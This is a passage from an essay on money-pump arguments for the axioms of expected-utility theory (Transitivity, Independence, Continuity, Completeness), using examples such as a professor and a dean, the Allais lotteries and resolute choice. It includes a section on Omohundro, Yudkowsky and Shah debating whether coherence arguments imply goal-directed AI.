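With one offer left, she always swaps. Suppose there are two offers left and she holds C. If she swaps, she will hold B with one offer left and end up with A−. If she refuses, she will still hold C and end up with B. She prefers A− to B, so she swaps. By the same reasoning, if she holds A with two offers left, she ends up with B. Accepting the first of the three offers therefore leads to A−, and refusing it leads to B. She prefers A−, so she makes all three swaps and pays for a contract she could have kept for nothing.

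This argument has a weakness, because it relies on predictions about what she would do after making a mistake. Suppose she expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would get muddled, refuse the other two and be left with C. She expects to end up with B, which she prefers to C, if she refuses the first offer, so she refuses it. She therefore regards accepting as a mistake, and she expects to get muddled only after a mistake. A rational person can consistently hold these beliefs, and refusing saves her $20.

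### Paying up front

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this problem with a scheme that they call the Upfront Money Pump. The dean again plans three offers, but the meeting now ends as soon as she accepts one:

1. She can pay $20 to keep A and leave, which gives her A−.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C.

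If she turns down all three offers, she keeps A for free. But at the third offer, she would take C over A. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between B now and C later, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A− now and B later. She takes A−, so she pays the dean $20 to end the offers and keep A.

At each of the three points, the choice that backward induction recommends would end the meeting. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call decision problems of this kind BI-terminating. A professor who makes no mistakes never hears the second offer, so Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't need to assume that she would recover from a mistake. They assume only that she is rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at any point she can reach without a mistake.

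Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose that refusing the first offer is not a mistake, so she is still rational when she hears the second. If refusing the second were not a mistake either, she would still be rational at the third, where she would take C. But at the second offer she can foresee this, and she prefers B to C, so refusing B would be a mistake. She would therefore take B. At the first offer she can foresee this, and she prefers A− to B, so refusing the first offer is a mistake, which contradicts the assumption.

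The same proof fails for the persistent dean. To show that refusing his first offer is a mistake, we would need to know that accepting it leads to A−. But accepting doesn't end the meeting, and if accepting is a mistake, we can't assume she would choose rationally afterwards.

A professor with a utility function loses no money in the Upfront Money Pump. With scores of 5,800, 5,900 and 6,000, she would take C at the third offer, so she refuses the first two and gets C for free. In any finite series of offers with no chance events, backward induction leads an agent with a fixed ranking to the best result it can reach. If the agent can keep what it has by refusing every offer, that result is at least as good as what it started with.

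The pump also works on longer cycles. The exploiter first lets the agent pay to keep what it has, then offers the other options in the cycle one by one. The loss can be large. Suppose the professor would always pay one cent more for A than for B, for B than for C, and for C than for A, whatever the overall price. The dean can then offer her A for $1,000,000.02, then B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, and so on down to C for one cent. She prefers each offer to the next, so she accepts the first. A professor on $5,000 a year could not pay this, and few people's preferences would stay the same over such a wide range of prices.

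Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that doesn't use backward induction. The agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, then swaps an A for a C, a C for a B, and a B for an A at a small cost. It ends up with one of each again and less money. The agent prefers making each swap to not making it, whatever it does about the other two. But the pump works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, and only if the agent's preferences don't depend on how many of each it already has, so it doesn't apply to the professor, who can't hold three posts at once.

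### Where the fault lies

One might object that the professor makes no mistake when she pays the first $20, since she knows that she would otherwise end up with B, and she prefers A− to B. Gustafsson agrees that her choice is rational given her preferences. He blames the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't count on herself to refuse all three offers.

Brian Hedden compares such an agent to the two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best for them given the other's choice, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If this can happen to two rational people, perhaps it can happen to one person's earlier and later selves too. Gustafsson replies that the players in a prisoner's dilemma want different things, whereas the professor wants the same things at every stage of the meeting. This reply seems right, because it would be strange if someone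 who always had the same aims, and knew what she had already done, could not cooperate with herself.

Arif Ahmed defends cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. Roughly, an agent should avoid any option that might lead, through permissible choices, to a result it would never pick from the full list. The professor would never pick A− from a list that also included A, so she should refuse to pay the dean. Critics reply that backward induction still shows she is irrational, and Ahmed answers that she has at least avoided exploitation. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant to whether her preferences are rational, but it is a good answer for anyone interested in a utility function mainly as protection against losses.

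However, Gustafsson also has a pump for people who follow Ahmed's rule. Suppose the professor is about to draw one of the three contracts at random. Whichever she draws, the dean will offer, for $40, to exchange it for the one she prefers to it (C for A, A for B, or B for C). We assume she would pay that much. Before the draw, he says he will drop the later offer if she pays him $20.

If she refuses, she ends up with a one-in-three chance of each contract and $40 less. If she pays, she gets the same chances and loses only $20, so she pays. She could have had the draw for free by turning down both offers. Self-regulation can't help her, because both her initial options lead to a result she would never pick from the full list.

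### Indifference and transitivity

Someone can violate Transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Suppose a coffee drinker judges coffee only by its taste. She can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so she is indifferent between the cups in each pair. But she can taste the difference between one and three, and prefers three. No utility function fits these preferences, since the two indifferences require all three cups to have the same utility.

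The Upfront Money Pump doesn't work on her directly, because it needs a strict preference at each step. Gustafsson solves this by souring some of the options, which means making them slightly worse in a way she cares about. Suppose a café charges nothing for one lump, 1p for two and 2p for three. She now prefers one lump to two, because they taste the same and one is cheaper, and she prefers two to three for the same reason. But if the better taste of three lumps is worth more than 2p to her, she still prefers three to one. Her strict preferences now form a cycle, which the café can exploit as the dean did.

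This method assumes that a small charge always breaks a tie. If an agent is indifferent between X and Y, she must prefer X to having Y and a penny less. That is a special case of Transitivity, so someone who doubts Transitivity may well also doubt this assumption. For instance, someone might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remain indifferent if the trip to Boston costs $1.

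Gustafsson replies that indifference of this kind is no different in practice from a preferential gap, and that a separate money pump deals with gaps. His argument for Transitivity therefore assumes Completeness. Without it, someone could prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C. Her preferences would violate Transitivity, but souring A or C might not remove the gap. Whether such gaps lead to losses is a separate question.

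Gustafsson's other method is to use gambles. Suppose the coffee drinker lets a die decide how many lumps she gets:

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

If the die shows 1 or 2, gamble 1 gives her three lumps and gamble 2 gives her one, so gamble 1 is better. Otherwise, she is indifferent between their outcomes. She should therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. By the same reasoning, she should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1. This is again a cycle of strict preferences, but it doesn't need a penny to break ties.

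Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, objects that what a person prefers may depend on the event that decides the gamble. He imagines a mountaineer who doesn't know how fit she will be in a year. If she is very fit, all the climbs will be equally dull, and if she is unfit, all will be equally horrendous. She will prefer the highest peak to the lowest only if she is moderately fit, and even then she will be indifferent between the middle peak and either of the others. If her fitness decides which climb she gets, she will have only one strict preference among the three gambles, so there is no cycle to exploit.

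The obvious fix is to use a die instead of her fitness. Mongin argues that this doesn't help, because her fitness is still uncertain and a full description of the possibilities has to include it. This seems too strict, because if the die has nothing to do with her fitness, seeing it land on 1 gives her no reason to change her mind about the climbs. Mongin also points out that an agent might give one of the events a probability of zero, which would break the cycle. But it would be unreasonable to be certain that an ordinary die won't show 1 or 2.

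### What counts as the same outcome

All of these pumps assume that the agent ends up with something it could have had for less. The professor might deny this by saying that A− is fine in itself, but that "A− when I could have kept A" is a different outcome, which she likes less than B. With these preferences she refuses to pay the dean up front. Because she treats the two as different outcomes, her preferences need not contain a cycle.

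Sometimes a finer description like this is clearly right. Suppose someone's preferences look cyclic because he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. He may feel that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one are different outcomes, and his preferences are transitive once he lists the two outcomes separately.

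But if an agent can redescribe outcomes without limit, no series of choices could violate Transitivity. Gustafsson therefore counts two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. The would-be mountaineer may reasonably care whether he is a coward, so staying at home counts as two different outcomes, depending on whether it is cowardly. In the original scheme, however, the professor can no longer keep A by the time she chooses between A− and B. Gustafsson argues that it would be irrational for her to care about that lost chance for its own sake, just as it is irrational to finish a bad meal because one has paid for it.

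That reply works less well for the Upfront Money Pump, where she can still refuse all three offers when she decides whether to pay. Gustafsson answers that she can predict that she won't keep A, so she should already treat it as lost. This seems the weakest step in his argument. Many people hate being cheated, and the professor might find it humiliating to pay a dean for her own contract. It isn't obvious why she may care about cowardice but not about this humiliation.

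Gustafsson acknowledges that he is restricting what people may rationally prefer, which purely formal decision theory does not do. A money pump can therefore show that cyclic preferences are irrational only if we already have some idea of what is reasonable to care about. However, a professor who really does hate being cheated will avoid the loss and keep her $20, whether or not that aversion is reasonable.

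### From professors to machines

Steve Omohundro used money pumps in an early argument about how advanced AI systems would behave. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She would drive around in circles, wasting time and energy, even if nobody tried to exploit her.

He argued that competition tends to eliminate this kind of behaviour. In a market, other agents have an incentive to find someone's inconsistencies and make money from them, and competing species have a similar incentive in evolution. But these pressures act only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. An AI system that could rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness and remove those that did not take too many resources to fix. He thought that, in the limit, it would behave like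 the rational agent of economic theory.

The qualification about expense matters because a system that had to remove every inconsistency might satisfy its preferences less well, as Camara's greedy agent showed.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the lecture, also predicts that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and explicitly "represent them as economic utility functions". Money pumps don't support this prediction, since behaving as if it maximised a utility function is enough for a system to avoid the losses. Omohundro's separate reason was that a system that expects to rewrite itself needs to make its present goals clear, so that later versions will still pursue them. That is a good reason to write the goals down, but they could be written as a list of aims or a set of rules.

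Yudkowsky illustrates the money pump with pizza in his essay on coherent decisions. Someone prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accepts two free swaps, from pineapple to onion and from onion back to mushroom. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy because the person could have kept the original slice and the penny.

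Yudkowsky admits that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute. But he argues that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, and we can't see it defeating its own purposes, its preferences will look consistent to us. It may still go in circles when avoiding them would take too much computation, but we wouldn't notice. So it may make sense for us to think of it as having a consistent ranking.

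### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that a consistent ranking may tell us very little about whether a system is goal-directed. People who worry about advanced AI often expect it to be goal-directed, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, explains as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah's objection, as summarised in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising one doesn't show that a system has goals.

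Any behaviour maximises some utility function if the outcomes are entire histories of what the agent observes and does. One such function gives the agent 1 point for every step at which it does what it would in fact do, and nothing from the first departure onwards, so its actual behaviour gets the highest possible score. By this construction, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function, and so does the professor if she spends the whole day paying the dean to move her through the same cycle of options.

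Treating whole histories as outcomes takes redescription as far as it can go. Every history includes everything that came before, so the professor never returns to an outcome she has already left, and there can be no cycle. But this also makes the protection from money pumps worthless, because she always gains according to the utility function that fits her behaviour, even as she hands over her savings.

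The reply to Shah is that the argument works again if we limit outcomes to what the agent cares about. If the professor cares only about her post, her salary and her savings, going round in a circle leaves her worse off by her own standards. A passenger who pays £20 for a round trip on a steam railway also ends up where she started with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted the ride. The two behave in much the same way, and only the difference in what they want makes the professor a victim of exploitation.

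We may be able to infer something about what an AI system wants from its training. Suppose a company trains a delivery robot by scoring how many parcels it delivers on one battery charge. A robot that drives in circles will score badly, so training will tend to remove the habit. We then have good reason to expect the robot to have consistent preferences about parcels and battery power, but this expectation depends on how the company trained it as well as on the theorem.

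Shah would accept this. He thought people were likely to build goal-directed systems, but because of facts about people and how they build AI, which the theorems don't provide. According to the comment on his argument, it is technically sound but misses an important connection between having a utility function and having goals. Grace also argues against him, though the title of her essay claims only that coherence arguments imply "a force" towards goal-directed behaviour. Omohundro's self-improving system illustrates how such a force could work. If it cares about delivering parcels and notices that it is driving in circles, it has a reason to change, but a robot that cares only about twitching has no such reason.

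## Money pumps and attitudes to risk

An agent can rank certain outcomes with a single utility function and still not maximise expected utility when it takes risks. Suppose a game-show contestant assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 100 to winning $1 million and 115 to winning $5 million. She values a lottery by averaging these utilities over all the tickets, but counts every ticket that wins nothing twice. An even chance of $1 million or nothing is then worth about 33 to her (100 ÷ 3), instead of its expected utility of 50.

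Since she has a number for every lottery, her preferences contain no cycles, and the dean's schemes would not work on her. Anyone trying to exploit her would have to use chance.

### Where the average comes from

One argument for averaging is that it gives better results in the long run. Carlsmith compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who takes the gamble often enough, with a fresh draw each time, will almost certainly save about ten times as many people. But the argument doesn't apply to someone who faces the choice only once, or whose gambles all depend on the same unknown fact and so succeed or fail together.

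*On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, describes a similar result that Stuart Armstrong published in 2009. An agent that faces many independent lotteries, none of them too variable, should end up close to maximising expected utility even if it rejects Independence. The essay objects that this assumes winnings are added together, whereas returns multiply when an investor keeps reinvesting everything.

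In the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, the average comes from Independence. With a suitable form of Continuity, the other axioms already guarantee a number for every lottery, but that number could depend on the probabilities in all sorts of ways. Independence adds that improving one part of a mixture always improves the whole, whatever the other part is. Each part then makes its own contribution, and on a suitable scale the value of a mixture is the average of the values of its parts:

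V(pX + (1−p)Z) = p·V(X) + (1−p)·V(Z)

Breaking a lottery down in this way until only sure outcomes are left gives its expected utility.

### The Allais choices

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to Independence. It uses four lotteries, each with 100 equally likely tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
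| Lottery 2 | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing |
| Lottery 3 | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 4 | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer lottery 1 to lottery 2, because it guarantees $1 million. They also prefer lottery 4 to lottery 3, because they will probably win nothing in either case and $5 million is a much bigger prize. The contestant has both preferences too. She values lottery 1 at 100 and lottery 2 at about 99.5, since (89 × 100 + 10 × 115) ÷ 101 = 99.5. She values lottery 3 at about 5.8 and lottery 4 at about 6.1.

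No expected-utility function fits these choices. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $1 million has a utility of 1 and winning $5 million has a utility of v. Preferring lottery 1 to lottery 2 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1v, so v must be less than 1.1. Preferring lottery 4 to lottery 3 requires 0.1v > 0.11, so v must be more than 1.1.

Tickets 1–89 pay the same in both lotteries of each pair, so by Independence they should make no difference. The other eleven tickets offer the same choice both times.

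The philosopher Elliott Thornley, commenting on *On The Independence Axiom*, defends both the axiom and Allais's choices. Winning nothing is more disappointing for someone who had a 99% chance of at least $1 million, so it may count as a different outcome in lottery 2. The essay's author replies that if any feature of the context can be part of the outcome, no choices could ever violate Independence. Another reader suggested a test that removes the disappointment, in which the money goes to a charity and the person choosing never learns the result. At least one person who considered this test would still make Allais's choices. Our contestant cares only about money, so Thornley's defence doesn't apply to her.

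### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

Suppose the contestant holds lottery 3. The host makes her two offers:

1. Before the draw, she can pay $10 to swap lottery 3 for lottery 4.
2. The host draws a ticket and says only whether its number is below 90. If it is, she has won nothing. If it isn't, she can pay another $10 to swap lottery 4 back for lottery 3.

She accepts the first offer because she prefers lottery 4. If the number is 90 or above, lottery 3 is now a certain $1 million, worth 100 to her. Lottery 4 is now a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which she values at 10 × 115 ÷ 12, or about 96. So she pays to switch back, which leaves her with the lottery she started with and $20 less. If the number is below 90, she has lost $10. Either way, she would have done better to refuse both offers.

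In *Money pumping* (2009), Armstrong calls this a weak money pump. It leaves the agent where it would have been if it had never traded, but the draw has taken place. The host therefore needs a new lottery before he can do it again, whereas the dean could start again at once.

Armstrong gives a short proof that Independence protects against weak money pumps. It uses the axiom in this form: if a mixture of A and C is better than a mixture of B and D in the same proportions, then A is better than B or C is better than D. If an agent swaps its lottery for a better one and a draw then decides which part of the lottery it gets, at least one result of the draw leaves it with something better than it would have had without the swap. The same reasoning applies to every later trade and draw, so at least one sequence of results leaves the agent ahead. No series of trades can therefore be certain to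 return it to its starting position with less money.

The contestant breaks this condition because she prefers lottery 4 to lottery 3 before the draw but won't prefer it afterwards, whichever group of tickets the number falls in. Anyone else who breaks it can be exploited in the same way.

Armstrong adds that an agent can avoid the loss by looking ahead. If the contestant knows about both offers, she can see that she would pay to undo the first swap, so she keeps lottery 3.

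### A pump that works with foresight

Gustafsson has a scheme that works even if she looks ahead. She now starts with lottery 4, and the host again makes two offers:

1. Before the draw, she can pay $10 to keep lottery 4 and hear no more offers.
2. If she refuses and the number is 90 or above, she can swap lottery 4 for a certain $1 million, free of charge.

She predicts by backward induction that she would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave her with lottery 3, since she would win $1 million on tickets 90–100 and nothing otherwise. She prefers lottery 4 minus $10 to lottery 3, so she pays $10 to accept the first offer. But she could have kept lottery 4 without paying by refusing both offers.

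According to Gustafsson, this argument, like the Upfront Money Pump, relies on backward induction, Decision-Tree Separability and the agent's willingness to pay some small amount for what she prefers. It also assumes that it is irrational to pay for something one could keep by refusing every offer, and that preferences that would force someone into an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational even for people who never meet such a host.

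The scheme itself doesn't require Completeness or Transitivity, but it works only against people whose preference reverses when they mix each option with the same third prospect. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem requires a stronger form of Independence, in which the original preference must remain after the mixing.

Suppose someone prefers a certain $1 million to a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million but is indifferent between lotteries 3 and 4. Gustafsson sours the $1 million by taking a dollar off it, and the person still prefers it to the gamble. But taking a dollar off the prizes in lottery 3 makes it worse than before and therefore, by Transitivity, worse than lottery 4. This reversal in the person's preferences lets the host exploit them.

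Gustafsson again assumes Completeness, as in the argument for Transitivity, because souring doesn't work on someone with a preferential gap, here between lotteries 3 and 4. His case for the full axiom is therefore only as strong as his case for Completeness, which needs a separate money pump.

Allais's choices alone don't reveal what someone would prefer if only tickets 90–100 were left. Gustafsson has another pump that works whatever that preference is. The host will toss a coin and give the contestant lottery 3 on heads or lottery 2 on tails. After the toss, he will offer to swap lottery 3 for lottery 4, or lottery 2 for lottery 1, and charge her $20. She would accept either swap. Before the toss, he offers to cancel the later offer if she pays him $10.

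If she refuses, she has a 50% chance of $1 million, a 5% chance of $5 million and a 45% chance of nothing, and she pays $20. If she accepts, she has the same chances and pays only $10. So she pays the $10, although she could have had those chances for free. The only new assumption is that a lottery with the same chances and smaller prizes is worse, and even the philosopher Lara Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger principle.

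The same pump works against a pattern of choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. For a $100 prize, many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Yellow pays the same in both bets of each pair, so it has the same role as tickets 1–89.

### Continuity

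Gustafsson admits that his argument for Continuity uses only something close to a money pump. The tenant by the river, who would give up a balcony to avoid any risk of a flat a kilometre away, violates Continuity.

Suppose an agency has promised her a riverside flat with a balcony, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that she will get the distant flat instead. If a balcony is worth more than £50 to her, she will pay £50 to remove the risk. She would pay the same £50 if the risk were one in a billion, so the agency can collect a fixed amount for giving up almost nothing.

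This isn't a sure loss, because there is a small chance that the £50 saves her from the distant flat. Gustafsson needs the further principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change in the chances. He concedes that this may be less plausible than the principle against sure losses. He also mentions Stochastic Leximin, a rule that satisfies the other three axioms and whose followers can't be pumped for a sure loss. Under this rule, the better lottery is the one with the smaller chance of the worst outcome or, if those chances are equal, the smaller chance of the next worst, and so on.

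If an agent violates only Continuity, there may be no real-valued function that represents its preferences over lotteries. The tenant ranks lotteries over her three flats by the chance of living by the river, and breaks exact ties by the chance of also having a balcony. Both chances are averages, so her preferences satisfy Independence. But each chance of living by the river is compatible with a whole range of chances of also having a balcony, so by Debreu's argument no real-valued function can represent her ranking of lotteries, even one that isn't an average. A real-valued function can still represent her ranking of the three flats themselves.

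Armstrong's proof doesn't use Continuity, so it still shows that she is protected from sure losses. This protection therefore doesn't require a single utility function. The difference may rarely matter in practice. As a comment on *Money pumping* points out, a continuous ranking can usually approximate a discontinuous one as closely as one likes. For example, a utility function that gave the river an enormous but finite weight would nearly always rank options as the tenant does.

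### Resolute choice and risks already borne

The contestant pays the host $10 only because she expects to accept the $1 million later. She could instead decide before the draw to keep lottery 4, and then turn down the $1 million. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach, called resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent compares plans for the whole decision tree at the start, adopts the best one and carries it out without reconsidering. If the contestant can rely on herself to do this, she has no reason to pay.

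In a theorem published in 1988, the economist Peter Hammond showed that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible. The second condition is essentially Decision-Tree Separability. *On The Independence Axiom* points out that carrying out one's plans is enough to prevent losses to money pumps, so an agent that uses resolute choice can drop the second condition and Independence with it.

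Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, defends the same behaviour in a different way. He argues that a risk someone has already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. On this view, the contestant never starts to prefer the million. When she hears that the number is 90 or above, she still takes tickets 1–89 into account, so she compares 6.1 with 5.8, as she did before the draw, instead of 96 with 100, and is happy to keep lottery 4.

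Both approaches lose some of the computational benefit of a utility function, because one value per state is no longer enough. The contestant also has to remember what might have happened earlier. Offered a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, she should take the million if the other 89 tickets would have paid $1 million, and gamble if they would have paid nothing.

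### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson distinguishes six ways to be resolute and rejects all of them as answers to money pumps. In one, the contestant still prefers the million when the host offers it, but refuses it because of her plan. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to act against a preference that already accounts for everything the contestant cares about. She adopted the plan because it was better than her alternatives before the draw, but she no longer faces those alternatives.

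Adopting the plan might instead change her preferences, so that she no longer wants the million. Gustafsson replies that if she has to replace her preferences to stay safe, the original ones were at fault. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it matters little to someone who only wants to avoid losses. More relevant to her is his other reply, that changing her preferences is an extra option that wasn't in the original decision tree, and in some trees it might cost more than it saves. The same applies if she makes herself unable to accept the million.

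She might also care about keeping to her plan, and count "$1 million after breaking my plan" as a worse outcome than $1 million. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for it no longer apply, just as he thought it irrational for the professor to mind being money-pumped.

*On The Independence Axiom* answers that an agent whose preferences were always about whole plans doesn't have to act against or change them. That is true of Machina's version of the contestant. The essay's main example, an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth, is less convincing. Readers objected that its choices fit expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function, and so satisfy Independence. The author agrees that maximising growth and maximising expected log wealth coincide when gains multiply, but says they don't when gains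 add.

### What the contestant is trying to achieve

The best answer to Gustafsson is in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), where Thoma asks whether an agent's ends include lotteries or only their outcomes.

Suppose the contestant values some lotteries for their own sake, perhaps because she likes security. Before the draw, she most wants lottery 4. Once she hears that the number is 90 or above, she most wants a guaranteed $1 million. At each point she does as well as she can by her own ends, so it is hard to accuse her of choosing bad means to them. It is hard even to criticise her for losing money, because if she values security enough, she might reasonably take a guaranteed $9 over a lottery that pays either $10 or $11.

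Now suppose she cares only about how much money she ends up with. Paying $10 for a lottery she could have kept is then clearly a mistake. But her preference for the million over the gamble is now only an opinion about how to pursue her ends, rather than one of those ends. She prefers $5 million to $1 million and $1 million to nothing, but those preferences don't settle whether she should gamble. She can therefore keep to her plan without failing to serve any of her ends.

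Thoma concludes that the case for Independence treats preferences between lotteries as ends at one step and only as means at another. This seems a strong objection to Gustafsson's claim that the contestant can't rationally refuse the million. Gustafsson's best reply is that the contestant's reasons should still come from what is now possible. Someone who walked into the studio at that moment, with the same options and the same attitude to money, would take the million, and it is hard to see why an earlier draw should lead the contestant to choose differently.

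But this reply restates Decision-Tree Separability. The principle requires agents to ignore their earlier plan, and those who reject it can stop the pump by keeping to that plan. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical essay on Gustafsson's book, likewise points out that his whole series of arguments, including the case against resolute choice, relies on this principle.

A commenter on *On The Independence Axiom* defends the axiom by arguing that an agent that violates it passes up something it would prefer in its present circumstances. But the essay quotes Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, as arguing that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that people stop caring about a possibility once they learn it didn't happen. That assumption seems reasonable for someone who wants only money, but it is less obvious for someone who cares about fairness.

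### A couple and a coin

Philosophers have mostly discussed these problems in connection with aversion to risk or ambiguity, but Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, point out that similar arguments apply to preferences for fairness. In Machina's example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind who gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. This violates Independence, which implies that a toss between two equally good options is as good as either. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother gives her the treat and doesn't want to toss again.

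Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about how she distributes the treat. Abigail getting it fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, and once the descriptions of the outcomes include this difference, the mother's preferences no longer violate Independence.

Garrabrant's example, which *On Money-Pump Arguments* cites as a rational violation of Independence, is a married couple choosing where to live. Suppose Alice and Bob score three places as follows:

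| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 2 | 6 | 10 |

To be fair to both, they multiply Alice's expected score by Bob's. Boston gets 12 and Atlanta gets 10, so they prefer Boston to Atlanta. But a fair coin toss between the two cities gives Alice an expected score of 3.5 and Bob 4, for a product of 14, so they prefer the toss to either city.

Suppose the coin lands on Atlanta. If they now judge their options afresh, another toss is again worth 14 and Atlanta only 10, so they will pay for a second toss. They would also pay if it had landed on Boston. A friend who kept offering new tosses could keep charging them. But if they treat the first toss as final, as Machina's mother does, the friend gets nothing.

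In Garrabrant's own version, Bob has an 80% chance of getting a job in California, and he and Alice will move there if he does. Otherwise, they have to choose between Atlanta and Boston. Planning on Atlanta gives expected scores of 2.6 for Alice and 8.4 for Bob, with a product of about 21.8. Planning on Boston gives 2 and 9.2, with a product of 18.4. They plan on Atlanta because its product is higher. This choice favours Alice, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants.

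If Bob doesn't get the job, someone might offer Alice and Bob a move to Boston instead for a penny. A couple who forgot about California would pay, but Alice and Bob refuse because they still take Bob's lost chance into account. Nobody can exploit them as long as they continue to do so.

Gustafsson's reply to Machina could work here too. If moving to Atlanta after Bob had a fair chance of California is a different outcome from moving there without that chance, their preferences may satisfy Independence after all. Caring about this difference seems at least as reasonable as the mother caring about a fair toss, and more reasonable than a contestant caring about tickets that didn't win.

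Alice and Bob could still miss out by refusing Boston. If Bob could compensate Alice for moving there and still be better off than in Atlanta, they would both gain from a deal. Garrabrant's example assumes that Bob can't do this.

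## Incomplete preferences and whether they lead to losses

A single utility function either ranks one of any two options above the other or ties them, so it leaves no room for preferential gaps. The money pumps against cycles and against Allais's choices don't show that gaps are a mistake. Gustafsson's full arguments for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity assume Completeness, and in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* he argues that the pump for Transitivity fails if gaps are permissible. His case for expected utility therefore needs a separate money pump for Completeness.

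Completeness is less demanding than it may seem. Bossaerts and colleagues doubted that anyone has preferences over every pair of possible bundles of goods. Gustafsson answers that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them. A pocket calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and a person could likewise have a method for ranking any two bundles.

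Philosophers usually detect gaps with the small-improvement argument, which Sartre's young man illustrates. Better boots don't settle his choice between his mother and the Resistance, so he either has a gap or violates Transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments* (2025), van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens work out exactly when such arguments reveal incompleteness. They add that these arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably reveal one only if the preferences are complete. That seems right for the young man, since his preferences are intransitive if he has no gaps, whereas with gaps he can pick any option as long as he prefers no other to it.

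### A loss that preferences permit

Suppose the young man has joined the Resistance and has a pair of good boots. A recruiter who wants the boots tells him in advance that he will have two choices:

1. He can stay in the Resistance with his boots, or hand them in and go home to his mother.
2. If he goes home, he can stay there or rejoin in worn-out boots.

His preferences allow him to go home, because he doesn't prefer fighting in good boots to being with his mother. Once he is home, they also allow him to rejoin, because he doesn't prefer being with his mother to fighting in worn-out boots. If he does both, he has exchanged good boots for worn-out ones and gained nothing in return.

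The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a scheme like this in 1997, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. It is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it. The professor with cyclic preferences had to pay the dean or act against a preference, whereas the young man can stay in the Resistance or remain at home without going against any of his preferences. The scheme is also an unreliable way to make money, since the recruiter may gain only some boots in exchange for a fighter.

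If the young man makes both swaps, it isn't obvious which one was the mistake. At the second choice, he might reason that he must have had a good reason to go home and so should stay there. Gustafsson rejects this reasoning because it violates Decision-Tree Separability, under which the young man should ignore the good boots once they are gone.

He blames the first choice instead. The young man has no reason to regret rejoining, since he doesn't prefer staying with his mother to what he ended up with. But he does have a reason to regret going home, because that was when he gave up something he prefers to what he has now.

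### The Precaution Money Pump

From this verdict Gustafsson derives a rule of precaution. Roughly, an agent should not give up an option if it would then have to choose between a slightly worse version of that option and something it doesn't prefer to the worse version. The argument has four steps:

1. Going home and then rejoining in worn-out boots is irrational, because the young man could have kept the good ones.
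2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's preferences and credences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational. Gustafsson calls this the Principle of Rational Decomposition.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, rejoining is not irrational, so going home must be.
4. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later. Going home is therefore irrational even if the young man would have stayed there.

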